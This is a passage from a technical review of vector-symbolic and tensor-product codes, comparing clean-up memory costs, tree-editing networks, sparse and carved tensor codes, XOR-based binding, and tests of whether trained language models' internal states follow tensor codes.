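The simplest clean-up multiplies the noisy vector by a matrix whose rows are the m known vectors, finds the largest of the m results, and outputs the row that produced it. If the vectors have n dimensions, this requires a table of m × n numbers and as many multiplications per lookup. With 50,000 words and 3,500 dimensions, the sizes Stewart and Eliasmith assumed, the table has 175 million numbers. By comparison, binding two vectors by fast Fourier transform takes roughly n log₂ n steps, about 41,000. The same table works for any number of structures, but a system that stores only a few sentences still needs all of it.

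Faster binding may not make a system faster. *HyperSpace* (Snyder, Capodieci and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary convolution codes with phase codes on spatial tasks. Binding takes fewer steps with phase codes, but total running times were similar because similarity search and clean-up took most of the time. Du and colleagues report that hardware designers concentrate on similarity search for the same reason, although encoding takes longer than search in some tasks, such as those with time series data.

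*Gram-Space* (Wang and Li, 2026) reduces memory use and computation time without losing accuracy when the vocabulary is small. Its test systems solve visual puzzles with 40 codebook vectors of at least 256 dimensions. Forty vectors span at most 40 dimensions, so each can be written as 40 coordinates in an orthonormal basis without changing any inner products. This cut the GPU memory use of complete models by a factor of up to 15.75 and made them up to 3.62 times faster. However, elementwise binding and circular convolution do not work on the coordinates, so the system must first restore the full vectors using the basis, which has as many numbers as the original codebook. The savings come from storing intermediate results as coordinates.

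For large vocabularies, a codebook with a regular pattern doesn't have to be stored in full. *Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) builds each codebook vector as a tensor product of log₂ n short vectors. The k-th short vector is (cos θₖ, sin θₖ) or (sin θₖ, −cos θₖ), depending on the k-th binary digit of the item's number. The computer stores only the log₂ n angles, which determine all n orthogonal vectors in the codebook.

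The search uses the same pattern. If u and v are the two halves of the noisy vector, all n scores can be computed by solving two problems of half the size, one for u cos θ + v sin θ and one for u sin θ − v cos θ. Each stage of splitting takes 3n operations. With n = 32,768, the total is about 1.5 million operations, compared with 1.07 billion for the full table.

In their simulations, capacity grew in proportion to n and stayed within a factor of two of the capacity of random codebooks. They needed about 128 dimensions per pair, but they counted a size as successful only if they recovered every pair correctly in all 30 trials. A simpler codebook of Walsh vectors did much worse, even with random vectors as the roles.

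They also tested a shortcut for ±1 codebooks, rounding each element of the noisy vector to the nearer of the two allowed values. This needs no table but is very error-prone. Even with one stored pair, the noise in each element of a convolution code is as large as the element itself, so about 16% of the signs come out wrong. The result is one of 2ⁿ possible sign patterns and is almost never in the codebook.

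Reliable clean-up also matters when a program changes what it has stored. To overwrite a role's filler, the program unbinds the old filler, cleans it up, subtracts the old pair and adds the new one. If the clean-up picks the wrong word, the subtraction leaves the old pair in the code and adds a spurious one, and both increase the crosstalk in all later lookups.

### Nesting and chunking

With unitary roles, the crosstalk in a nested structure depends on the number of terms in its fully expanded sum. "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" has five terms in Plate's encoding, so it needs about as many dimensions as a flat list of five pairs. Depth alone adds no crosstalk, which is the main advantage of fixed-size codes over tensor codes for sparse trees. At 33 dimensions per leaf, the earlier tree of depth 20 with 21 leaves fits into about 700 numbers, compared with 268 million for the exact tensor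 code.

This calculation assumes that all leaves have equal weight. Plate suggested that it is probably better to scale every vector to length 1, including the codes for subtrees. Each level of a binary tree then divides its contents by √2, so a leaf at depth D has weight 2^(−D/2) in a vector of length 1. Recovering it takes about 33 × 2ᴰ dimensions, so the required size again grows exponentially with depth. For the tree of depth 20, it is about 35 million dimensions.

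When a structure has too many terms for one vector, we can split it into chunks. Plate splits the string "abcdefgh" into "abc", "de" and "fgh". He encodes "abc" as s₁ = a + a ⊛ b + a ⊛ b ⊛ c, and the other two chunks in the same way as s₂ and s₃. The whole string is then s₁ + s₁ ⊛ s₂ + s₁ ⊛ s₂ ⊛ s₃, so no vector has more than three terms. To read the string, a controller cleans up the strongest item in the current vector. If the item is a letter, the controller outputs it. If it is a chunk, the controller puts the rest of the current vector on a stack and starts reading the chunk. Plate simulated this with 1,024 dimensions, directing the steps by hand.

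Chunking moves most of the storage into the codebook, because the clean-up memory has to contain every chunk. Suppose we store 1,000 items at 33 dimensions each. A single vector needs 33,000 numbers. With chunks of ten, we need 100 chunks for the items, 10 chunks of chunks and one top-level vector. These 111 vectors of 330 numbers come to about 37,000 numbers. In return, each lookup handles a short vector, and several structures can share a chunk. Plate recommended his codes for small, cohesive units and other kinds of memory for long unstructured lists.

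### Products of unknown vectors

To unbind one vector from a product, we need to know all the others. Suppose an object's code is s = colour ⊙ shape ⊙ position, where each factor comes from a list of 100 vectors and we don't know which ones were used. Testing every combination would take a million comparisons.

*Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures* (2020) introduced resonator networks, which search many combinations at once. The network keeps an estimate of each factor, initially the sum of all 100 candidates. To update the colour, it unbinds s with the current estimates of shape and position, then cleans up the result by blending the listed colours according to their similarity to that result. It repeats this for each factor until the estimates stop changing.

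In the first update, the unbound vector contains the right colour once and 9,999 noise terms. With 1,500 dimensions, the right colour scores about 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.6, so the first blend is weighted only slightly towards the right colour. But a better colour estimate reduces the noise in the estimates of shape and position, which then improves the colour estimate.

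The process is not guaranteed to converge, but in simulations it usually finds the right factors as long as the number of combinations is below a limit that grows with the square of the dimension. *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization* (2019) compares the method with six alternatives, whose limits were almost two orders of magnitude lower. *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026) measured slower growth for three factors, using random vectors produced with disordered optics. The limit was 10.9 × n^1.56 combinations, where n is the dimension, so a million combinations take about 1,500 dimensions.

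A tensor code can factor a single product without a search, because each row of f ⊗ r is a multiple of r. The tensor product of three factors with 10 numbers each has 1,000 numbers, fewer than the resonator needs for the same lists. But we can read the factors off the rows only if the tensor contains one product rather than a sum of several.

### Clean-up that a network learns

A finite codebook does not suit continuous quantities. Spatial semantic pointers represent a position by raising a role vector to a fractional power, so the valid vectors form a continuous surface. The usual clean-up compares the noisy vector with the vectors for a grid of positions, and a finer grid needs a larger codebook.

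Habashy and Eliasmith (2026), in *Geodesic Flow Matching for Denoising High-Dimensional Structured Representations*, train a network to do the clean-up. The network learns a direction of movement at every point, and following these directions in small steps turns a noisy vector into a valid one. The standard version of this method trains on straight paths from noise to clean vectors. These paths cut through the inside of the sphere on which the valid vectors lie, so the vectors shrink on the way and lose some of the phase information that encodes position. Habashy and Eliasmith use arcs along the sphere instead, which improved similarity to the clean vector by about 10%. A network they trained to output the clean vector in one step blurred together many nearby positions.

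With little noise, a grid of 64 × 64 positions was nearly perfect and the learned method did no better. The learned method was clearly better only when the clean vector made up less than about 15% of the input, though it also did better in a simulated navigation task, in which spiking neurons tracked a moving agent for 60 seconds among 50 landmarks. The table gives the average position error in metres.

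| Neurons tracking position | Grid lookup | Learned, along arcs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.586 | 0.162 |
| 1,500 | 0.249 | 0.076 |
| 2,000 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| 2,500 | 0.083 | 0.078 |
| 3,000 | 0.070 | 0.064 |

With few neurons, the position estimate is noisy, and the grid makes it jump between neighbouring points, which disturbs the tracking. From 2,000 neurons on, the two methods are about equal. Habashy and Eliasmith report an error reduction of 72% with 1,500 neurons, but by their figures the reduction is 69% with 1,500 and 72% with 1,000. They also conclude that the learned method needs 40% fewer neurons, because it does as well with 1,500 as the grid does with 2,500. But the grid with 2,000 neurons was already more accurate than the learned method with 1,500, so the difference is smaller.

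The learned method does not save memory at this resolution. With 1,015 dimensions, the layer sizes in the paper give about 16 million weights, while the grid takes about 4 million numbers. But the network does not have to grow when the positions become finer, as the grid does.

### Tensor and fixed-size codes at equal size

A tensor code with random roles also has crosstalk. The overlap of two unrelated pairs is (f · f′)(r · r′). The factors have standard deviations of 1/√d_F and 1/√d_R, so the product has a standard deviation of 1/√(d_F d_R). A fixed-size code with n = d_F d_R dimensions has the same crosstalk. Qiu concludes that the two kinds of code store the same number of items per component, except when a structure binds many vectors together but superposes few of these products. In that case the tensor is far larger than its contents require.

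Random tensor codes are somewhat worse. Products of two random overlaps exceed four standard deviations about 100 times as often as a normal distribution does. Qiu's error bound doesn't account for this because it treats the terms of the product as independent. Also, the overlap between a wrong filler in the right role and the stored pair is f · f′, with a standard deviation of 1/√d_F rather than 1/√(d_F d_R).

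The next table compares codes of 1,024 numbers, with 1,024 possible fillers and known roles. The tensor codes use fillers and roles of 32 numbers each. Each entry is the proportion of wrong lookups, calculated with the normal approximation.

| Pairs | Fixed-size code | Tensor, random roles used as cues | Tensor, orthogonal roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.3% | 0 |
| 32 | 1.2% | about 16% | 0 |
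| 64 | 24% | about 48% | impossible with 32-number roles |

The tensor code's advantage therefore comes from independent roles, which allow every filler to be recovered exactly. The fillers then only need to differ from one another, so they can be short. Ten ±1 elements can distinguish 1,024 words, so 1,020 numbers can store 102 pairs exactly, while the fixed-size code can store about 31 at 99% accuracy. But fillers this short tolerate little noise, because one wrong sign turns a word into another.

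Short fillers also make the codebook smaller. With fillers of 32 numbers, the codebook for 1,024 words has 32,768 numbers, whereas the fixed-size code needs 1,048,576.

A tensor code with independent roles needs a role dimension for every role that might occur, while the size needed for a fixed-size code depends on how many roles are filled. If a structure fills 10 of 1,000 possible roles and each filler is a vector of 10 numbers, the tensor code takes 10,000 numbers and a fixed-size code takes about 330.

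Repeated fillers affect the codes differently. In an elementwise ±1 code, a repeated filler causes no more crosstalk than usual, because each copy has a different random role. In a convolution code with ordinary vectors, each copy adds a variance of about 2/n to that filler's score instead of 1/n, because the filler's own distortion no longer averages out. The effect is much larger in a tensor code with random roles. If the same word fills 10 other roles, its intrusions all point in the same direction, and its score has a standard deviation of √(10/d_R) instead of √(10/(d_F d_R)). With 32-number fillers and roles, this is 0.56 instead of 0.10, enough for a common word to displace the right answer quite often. Exact unbinding avoids the problem.

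## Tensor codes that spend less

Most of the space in an exact tree code is empty. The sentence "Some crocodile washed our happy thin donkey" makes a tree of 22 nodes, counting grammatical labels such as "noun phrase", while a code for binary trees up to depth 10 reserves 2,047 positions. In *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*, Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a network on such trees using the full tensor code, with space for every position. Later methods use far less space, but each gives up a guarantee of the full code.

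### Editing trees inside a trained network

Earlier networks used tensor codes for question answering, summarization and translation, but they processed the codes with ordinary neural layers. In the Differentiable Tree Machine, by Soulos and colleagues, only the operations car, cdr and cons can change a tree. Each tree position has its own role vector, and the role vectors are orthonormal, so the symbol at each position can be recovered exactly. The matrices for the three operations are computed from the role vectors and stay fixed during training.

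The network keeps a list of trees that starts with the input and ends with the answer. At each step, a transformer layer reads a compressed version of every tree in the list. It outputs a weight for each operation, weights that select the trees each operation works on, and a symbol for the root of any new tree. Choosing a single operation would give no useful gradient, so the network runs all three and adds the results in proportion to their weights. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the next entry in the list is 0.7 times the result of car, plus 0.2 times that of cdr, plus 0.1 times that of cons. Because the operations are linear, later operations act on each tree in this blend separately.

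By the end of training, the weights had settled near 0 or 1 without explicit pressure, so Soulos and colleagues could read each run as a program. One task required the network to add the words "was" and "by" to make a passive sentence, although no operation inserts words. The network learned to make an empty tree by applying cdr to a tree with only one child, and then to use cons with two empty trees and the new word as the root.

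In the tests, a network converts sentences to and from logical form, or carries out a series of car and cdr steps that a single symbol specifies. Training sentences had at most two adjectives. One test set used adjectives that never appeared in training, and another used three or four adjectives, which makes the trees two levels deeper. The table gives average accuracy alongside the best result from four other networks (a transformer, an LSTM and tree-based versions of both).

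| Task | New adjectives: tree machine | New adjectives: best other | Deeper trees: tree machine | Deeper trees: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car and cdr instructions | 94% | 66% | 93% | 74% |
| Active sentences and logical form | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Passive sentences and logical form | 100% | 0% | 100% | 19% |
| Active or passive to logical form | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% |

These averages do not show how often training fails, because Soulos and colleagues left out runs of the tree machine that stayed below 90% on the training data.

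The success on deeper trees depends on the built-in operations. When the network had to learn its own matrices for car, cdr and cons, it still got 99% with new adjectives, but accuracy on deeper trees fell from 100% to 35%. Legendre and colleagues had calculated all the weights of their tree-converting network by hand, whereas the tree machine learns which operations to apply, and to which trees, but not the operations themselves. Accuracy fell below 10% when the network had to pick a single operation or a single tree at each step during training instead of blending several.

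The machine keeps every guarantee for trees within its depth limit, so it needs a full-size tensor code. Each symbol vector is as long as the vocabulary, about 100 symbols, so one tree of depth 10 takes about 207,000 numbers. Most of the network's parameters are in the layer that compresses trees for the transformer.

### Storing only the filled positions

*Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (Soulos, Conklin and colleagues, 2024) replaces the tensor with a list of filler vectors, each stored with an integer that gives its position in the tree. In binary, the integer is Smolensky's path notation with an extra 1 in front, which preserves leading zeros. In the tree (a.(b.c)), the roles 0, 01 and 11 become 10, 101 and 111, so a is at position 2, b at 5 and c at 7. The root of any tree is at position 1.

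Editing a tree now takes only integer arithmetic:

- car keeps the entries at even positions and halves their positions.
- cdr keeps the entries at odd positions other than 1, and halves their positions, rounding down.
- cons doubles every position in the left tree, doubles every position in the right tree and adds 1, then joins the two lists.

In the example, cdr drops a and moves b and c to positions 2 and 3, which gives the list for (b.c).

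The list is equivalent to a tensor code with one-hot roles and the empty columns removed, so recovery is still exact. With fillers of 128 numbers, the list for the crocodile sentence takes 2,816 numbers plus 22 integers for the positions, while the full code takes 262,016 numbers. A tree with every position filled would take slightly more space as a list, because the list also stores the positions.

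The list no longer has a fixed size, so the network needs a different way to summarise a tree for the transformer. Soulos and colleagues replaced the large compression layer with attention, which computes a weighted average over any number of nodes. Like the original machine's roles, the list's one-hot roles are orthogonal, so they don't encode similarity between positions.

Blending reduces the savings because its weights never reach exactly zero. Each step adds copies of other trees with small weights, and after many steps most positions are filled. To prevent this, Soulos and colleagues keep only the nodes with the largest vectors and delete the rest, which makes the representation inexact. The table compares three versions of the machine on the task with active sentences and logical form.

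| Version | Parameters | Memory | Relative running time | Deeper trees: best run | Deeper trees: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 million | 12.3 GB | 34 | 100% | 100% |
| Sparse | 1 million | 9.7 GB | 2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Sparse, largest 1,024 nodes kept | 1 million | 1.8 GB | 1 | 95% | 86% |

Pruning saved most of the memory, and only the pruned version lost accuracy.

The sparse machine can also handle tasks for which the original could not fit even one example into memory. One task translates between two small programming languages, with trees up to depth 14. Another turns English questions into database queries, with trees up to depth 16. With fillers of 128 numbers, a full code of depth 16 has 16.8 million numbers, while the 2,048 nodes that the sparse machine keeps have 262,144.

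On the programming task, the sparse machine got 100% on the ordinary test. When a variable name that never appeared in training replaced a familiar one, it averaged 43% across runs, with a best run of 61%, while two transformers got 3%. On the database task, it did worse than a transformer, with 73% against 88% on the ordinary test and 20% against 79% on question templates not in the training data.

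*Recursive Binding on a Budget* cites this work as evidence that sparse approximations degrade significantly on deep structures, but the results support a weaker claim. The unpruned version matched the original on deeper trees, and the pruned version was perfect on ordinary programs at depth 14. The database task has only about 500 training examples, so depth may not explain the poor results there, and no experiment varied depth alone. The clearest loss is the drop to 86% after pruning. Training is also unreliable. On a task that turns commands into action sequences, accuracy on longer sequences was 75% in the best of five runs but 34% on average.

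### Carving contexts out of a fixed tensor

Travis Pence, Daisuke Yamada and Vikas Singh fix the size of the tensor in advance, whatever the depth of the structure. Their method in *Recursive Binding on a Budget*, Orthogonal Subspace Carving, treats all the roles that apply to a filler, such as its whole path through a tree, as one context. To bind a filler to a context:

1. Represent the filler as p vectors of d numbers each.
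2. Join the names of the roles into one string, convert the string into a random seed, and use the seed to generate a set of orthogonal directions.
3. Remove from each of the p vectors its components along these directions, and rescale what is left to length 1.
4. Take the outer product of the p results, which has d^p numbers, and add it to the memory.

For example, if the context has the single direction (0, 0, 1), the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0, 0) and then (1, 0, 0).

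The context only determines what step 3 removes and is never a factor in the product, so a filler with 48 roles takes as much space as a filler with one. The program can regenerate the contexts' directions from the names of the roles, so contexts need no storage either. Because the seeds are arbitrary, similar contexts get unrelated directions.

To find the filler in a context, the program carves every filler in the codebook in the same way, takes the inner product of each resulting tensor with the memory, and picks the highest score. The correct filler scores 1 plus crosstalk. To find the size of the crosstalk, suppose the memory holds N bindings with independent random fillers and contexts. The inner product of two bound tensors is the product of the p inner products between their matching vectors. A random vector carved by a random context still points in a random direction in d dimensions,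 so each of these inner products has mean 0 and mean square 1/d. Their product has mean square 1/d^p. The N − 1 other bindings contribute uncorrelated errors, so their variances add:

standard deviation of the score = √((N − 1)/d^p)

With d = 128 and p = 2, the memory has 16,384 numbers. The standard deviation is 0.08 for 100 bindings and 0.25 for 1,000, the same as in a closed code with 16,384 dimensions. The codebook is smaller because each filler takes 2 × 128 = 256 numbers instead of 16,384. With 1,000 fillers, the memory and codebook together take about 272,000 numbers instead of 16.4 million.

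The formula assumes that every other tensor comes from an unrelated filler, but a lookup also has to reject wrong candidates, and many of these may be stored in other contexts. If a context removes only one direction out of 128, a filler hardly changes, and its tensors in two different contexts have an average inner product of about 0.98. A lookup could then detect that the filler is present but not which context it is in. Pence and colleagues therefore remove most of the dimensions. Accuracy was best when they kept only about √d of them, or 11 out of 128, which reduces the average inner product to about 0.007.

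However, candidates for the same context must now differ within the same 11 dimensions. The typical overlap between a wrong candidate and the right one is 1/11, instead of the 1/128 that the formula gives. Keeping more dimensions would reduce this overlap but make contexts harder to separate. The paper's appendix describes both effects the other way round.

With carving, recovery is inexact because contexts are only nearly separate, and direct unbinding is impossible. In the example, (0.8, 0, 0.6) also becomes (1, 0, 0), so no operation can recover which of the two vectors went in. The memory can confirm that a known filler is in a context but cannot return an unknown one. Pence and colleagues answer that other codes search a codebook after unbinding anyway, and that for several closed codes, scoring every candidate gives the same ranking as unbinding first. This is true for words from a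 fixed list, but it doesn't help if the filler is a new vector, which a tensor code with independent roles returns exactly. A program also can't move a whole subtree with one matrix, as car and cdr do. It would have to identify every leaf and bind it again in its new context.

The main experiment compared carving with 14 fixed-size codes on 1,000 bindings. Each binding had a different filler, and the codebook contained no other fillers.

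| Code | Numbers in the memory | Numbers including codebook | Correct lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed-size code, 4,096 dimensions | 4,096 | 4.1 million | 13.2% |
| Best fixed-size code, 8,100 dimensions | 8,100 | 8.1 million | 35.9% |
| Carving, d = 200 and p = 2 | 40,000 | 0.44 million | 99.8% |

The carved memory is five to ten times larger than the others, which explains the difference in accuracy. The earlier formula for lookups in random codes gives about 13%, 35% and 99.8% for these three cases. With memories of equal size, the fixed-size codes did slightly better, as Pence and colleagues acknowledge. Carving needs far less storage for the codebook. With 10,000 bindings, d = 80 and p = 3, it reached 99.85% accuracy with a total of 2.9 million stored numbers. Hadamard-derived linear binding, the strongest of the 14 codes, reached 97.2% with 3.4 billion, 1,178 times as many.

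This factor applies to a rival code that stores every codebook vector in full. A program could instead regenerate random fillers from seeds, as carving does with its contexts, though this takes extra computation. The codebook by Liu and colleagues also avoids storing full vectors. Carving is more useful if a network learns its fillers, because learned vectors can't be regenerated from seeds.

Carving takes more arithmetic per lookup than Hadamard-derived binding, about three times as much when p = 2, but it reads less memory. With memories of 40,000 numbers each, carving was faster at searching 10,000 fillers (0.31 milliseconds versus 1.19) but slower at searching 100 (0.16 versus 0.07).

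Pence and colleagues also compared carving with tensor codes at a single level of roles, using the smallest vectors that gave 99% accuracy. Both took the same space for 50 bindings. For 10,000, the tensor code needed vectors of 649 numbers and 6.9 million numbers in total, while carving with p = 3 needed 2.7 million. The tensor code also had crosstalk, since it fit 10,000 roles into 649 dimensions.

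In one test, networks learned to pick the right labels for a document or image from sets of up to 200,000. Across eight datasets and two measures, carving performed best in 7 of 16 comparisons, vector-derived binding in 6 and Hadamard-derived binding in 3. Pence and colleagues report that they could not reproduce the lead that earlier work had found for Hadamard-derived binding.

### A smaller tensor code that stays exact

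An appendix to the same paper describes a way to shrink tensor codes without any crosstalk. It replaces the outer product with the wedge product, which for two vectors is r ⊗ f − f ⊗ r. This matrix has zeros on its diagonal, and each entry below the diagonal is the negative of the matching entry above it, so a code needs only d(d − 1)/2 numbers instead of d². For a filler with c roles, the size falls from d^(c+1) to the number of ways to choose c + 1 items from d. With d = 128 and four roles, it falls from 34 billion numbers to 265 million.

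Recovery is exact if the roles are orthogonal to one another and every filler is orthogonal to every role. The fillers and roles therefore have to share d dimensions, whereas in a tensor code each can use all d. The wedge product also loses information about the roles, because swapping two of them only changes the sign of the result and the wedge product of a vector with itself is zero. A tree code could not use the same vector for "left" twice on one path, so it would need separate vectors for left and right at every level. For the short paths and long vectors in this example, each additional role still multiplies the size many times over.

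### Exact binding of bits

Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026), in *Beyond LLMs, Sparse Distributed Memory, and Neuromorphics*, describe a memory called VaCoAl that they say unbinds exactly at a fixed size. It works in the finite field with two elements, 0 and 1, in which addition is XOR. The code for a role R and a filler F is

R ⊕ shift(F)

where ⊕ is XOR and the shift is a fixed, reversible operation on the filler's bits. To unbind, we XOR the code with R and reverse the shift. With R = 1011 and F = 0110, moving each bit one place to the left in a circle gives 1100, and the code is 0111. XOR with 1011 gives 1100 again, and shifting back gives 0110.

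This is exact for a single pair, as are several other closed bindings. In their paper on Marcus's *The Algebraic Mind*, Chuma and colleagues combine pairs with XOR as well, and state that the result distinguishes "the dog bites the man" from "the man bites the dog". It doesn't. The code for the first sentence, leaving out the verb, is

agent ⊕ shift(dog) ⊕ patient ⊕ shift(man)

and exchanging dog and man only changes the order of the terms, which makes no difference to XOR. The shift marks which vectors are fillers but doesn't record which filler goes with which role. A further step in VaCoAl scrambles the code to spread similar inputs apart, but it cannot help, because identical inputs give identical outputs.

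Querying the code for the agent gives dog ⊕ man ⊕ shift⁻¹(patient). XOR with the random-looking residue, man ⊕ shift⁻¹(patient), flips about half the bits of "dog", so the result is no closer to "dog" than to any unrelated word. Chuma and colleagues recognise that the other pairs leave a residue, but this undermines their expectation that a majority vote against the vocabulary will remove it. Binary spatter codes avoid the problem by combining pairs with a majority rule, which keeps the result closer to the right filler than to unrelated words.

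In another example, the paper encodes a chain of eight facts, from "Amy loves Billy" to "Henry loves Amy". Removing seven of them with XOR leaves exactly the code for the eighth. This works only if we know the other seven. The remaining code is also the same for "Henry loves Amy" and "Amy loves Henry".

The exact matches in VaCoAl's large-scale tests come from lookup tables. The system splits an item's long bit string into 100-bit blocks, each with its own table. It divides each block by a fixed polynomial, uses the remainder as an address, and stores the item's label there. To look up an item, it computes the addresses again and takes a majority vote over the labels it finds. Two items collide if they share an address in any block, since one slot cannot give both labels.

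Collisions therefore limit the number of items. The tests used 2³⁴ slots, about 17 billion, divided among 64 to 2,048 blocks, so each block has a smaller table when there are more blocks. If the addresses behave like random numbers, an item in a memory of 500,000 has about a 0.2% chance of a collision in a given block when there are 64 blocks, and about 6% when there are 2,048. Chuma and colleagues say collisions become unavoidable at roughly 500,000 items. For nested structures in 1,000 bits with 100 blocks, they use log₂ 100 to estimate a limit of about seven levels, but report no experiment that tests it.

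The system can repair collisions or tolerate them. In software, the repair uses Python's standard hashing, and *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports that the output with full repair exactly matches that of an ordinary Python dictionary. Chuma and colleagues say this match depends on the number of candidates kept at each search step, the repair setting and the size of the tables. A version on a chip would have small tables and could guarantee exact matches only for small searches. All their measurements come from software, and the figures for hardware speed and power are projections.

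If the system tolerates collisions, errors accumulate with depth. Chuma and colleagues traced the academic ancestors of 64 Fields Medal winners through 57 generations in a database of about 470,000 scholars. At each generation, between 99.5% and 99.9% of the blocks agreed on the answer, and the product of these proportions had fallen to about 0.905 by the 56th generation. The researchers use this decline to rank paths, because more direct paths keep a higher score. The ranking disappears when the system repairs every collision.

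## What trained networks appear to use

Researchers designed all the codes described so far. Most neural networks instead learn their vectors by gradient descent, and their training doesn't specify how to combine a word with its position. One way to find out how such a network combines them is to fit a tensor code to its internal states, then check whether the network still works when the fitted vectors replace the original ones.

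*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced this test for recurrent networks, which read an input one item at a time and update a single state vector. McCoy and colleagues extended it to language models in August 2026 and call it DISCOVER.

### Substituting a fitted code for the real state

The test has four steps:

1. Record the network's state for many inputs.
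2. Choose the fillers and roles that each input contains. For the list "Q M Z", the fillers could be the letters and the roles their positions.
3. Compute W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b, with the matrix in brackets written out as one long vector. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the constant vector b by gradient descent until the result is as close as possible to the recorded state.
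4. For new inputs, give the rest of the network the fitted vector instead of its own state, and count how often the output is still correct. This proportion is the substitution accuracy.

The network's own weights stay the same throughout. W is needed because a network's state has a fixed length and can hold the same information in any basis. In the 2026 tests on small networks, the fillers and roles had 20 numbers each, and W mapped their 400 products to a state of 64 numbers.

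A tensor code may well fit a trained network poorly, because once we choose the roles, it requires that replacing one filler with another in a given role always shifts the state by the same vector, whatever the other fillers are. The 2018 study tested several choices of roles on networks that processed lists of up to six digits. The table gives the substitution accuracy.

| Task | Position from the left | Position from the right | Both positions | Same role for every digit |
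|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the list | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
| Reverse the list | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Alternate digits from the two ends | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
| Sort the digits | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

The roles that fit best depend on the task. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and a code that ignores order fits the sorting network almost as well as any other. Networks built to read and write trees matched only the code with tree positions. Networks that read and wrote in both directions matched none of the codes, but they copied only 83% of lists correctly.

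The results for ordinary sentences were much weaker. A code that ignored word positions approximated four sentence encoders of the time nearly as well as one that included them. The clearest exceptions came from a task in which a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. For SPINN, a tree-based encoder, the classifier gave the same answer for the fitted vectors as for the real ones 76% of the time with tree roles, and 58% of the time when all words shared a single role. On three other tasks, the choice of roles made no marked difference. McCoy and colleagues suggested that networks learn to encode structure only when their training task requires it.

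### Seven language models

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues first repeated the small letter experiments on four types of network, including transformers. Roles that combine a letter's positions counted from both ends gave a substitution accuracy above 99% in 11 of 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3% in the other. Roles made of a letter's two neighbours did worse every time, although there were 729 of them and only 21 of the positional roles, so having more adjustable vectors doesn't explain the good fits.

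Language models are harder to test because they produce a vector for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) at every layer. The researchers guessed that the vector for the full stop summarises the sentence before it. They tested this by training a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that vector alone, using five layers each of Gemma 3 27B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS-20B, Pythia 12B, Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. The decoder's accuracy was 100% for sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", usually above 85% for lists of three to five nouns, and usually above 50% for sentences with more varied grammar, where a single wrong word counted as a failure.

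They then gave the decoders fitted vectors. With subject, verb and object as the roles, the decoders again reproduced the simple sentences perfectly for all seven models. The decoders reproduced the lists about as well as they had from the real vectors. For the varied sentences, roles based on word order fit better than roles based on grammar. This remained true when new decoders had to output a parse of the sentence, which suggests that the full stop mostly stores word order.

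For the varied sentences, the decoders did better with the fitted vectors than with the real ones they had trained on. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's states approximately follow a tensor code and that the fit is a cleaner version of the same code. But the fit is computed from the correct list of words and roles, so it can restore details that the model's state has lost. The gain is evidence that the decoder relies on additive structure, but the state may contain less information than the fit.

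### Four domains in GPT-OSS

A decoder trained for the experiment may use information that the language model itself ignores. In the next experiment, GPT-OSS therefore had to produce the answers. The researchers replaced its vectors for every input token that varied between examples, at all 25 layers, and let the model continue from there. The six tasks cover arithmetic, logic, code and language:

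| Task | Example of what the model must do | Accuracy with its own vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | compute 7 + −6 × 3 | above 96% |
| Syllogisms | pick the first conclusion that follows from two premises | 76% |
| Code execution | predict the output of a short Python program | above 96% |
| Passive sentences | turn an active sentence into a passive one | 94% |
| Tense | change a sentence from past to present | above 96% |
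| Questions | turn a statement into a yes/no question | above 96% |

With the best roles, accuracy after substitution was within 2.4 percentage points of these figures on average for every task. The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective of the object" or "second letter of the list y". In these fits, each token's vector also contained a pair for every earlier token as well as its own. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" contains three pairs, and the role of "spy" in it combines the subject position with the position of the verb. Fits with only one pair per token did worse on all six tasks.

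These fits don't have the independent roles that exact recovery requires. The passive task uses 1,130 roles, and each role vector has 50 numbers, so at most 50 can be independent. Few enough roles occur together in one token's vector that those roles could still be independent. W also compresses the 5,000 products of filler and role components into the model's 2,880 numbers.

### Moving an adjective

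If a state is a sum of pairs, we can change one part of the structure by subtracting one pair's vector and adding another's. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted the vectors for "polite" as the object's adjective and added those for "polite" as the subject's adjective. GPT-OSS should then put the sentence into the present tense as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". It did so in 98.0% of the edits that moved an adjective from object to subject.

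Because the roles assume that later tokens carry traces of "polite", each edit changes all the vectors that should contain it. The researchers made 100 edits of each of 31 types, and on average 90.3% had the intended effect. Some of the others were:

- changing one number in an arithmetic problem: 97.8%
- moving a letter from one Python list to another: 95.0%
- moving a relative clause from the object to the subject: 95.8%
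- moving a prepositional phrase in the same way: 89.2%

Editing only a word's own vector worked almost as well for replacing the word, but much less well for moving it. A word's identity therefore seems to be mainly in its own vector, while its place in the structure is spread over several vectors.

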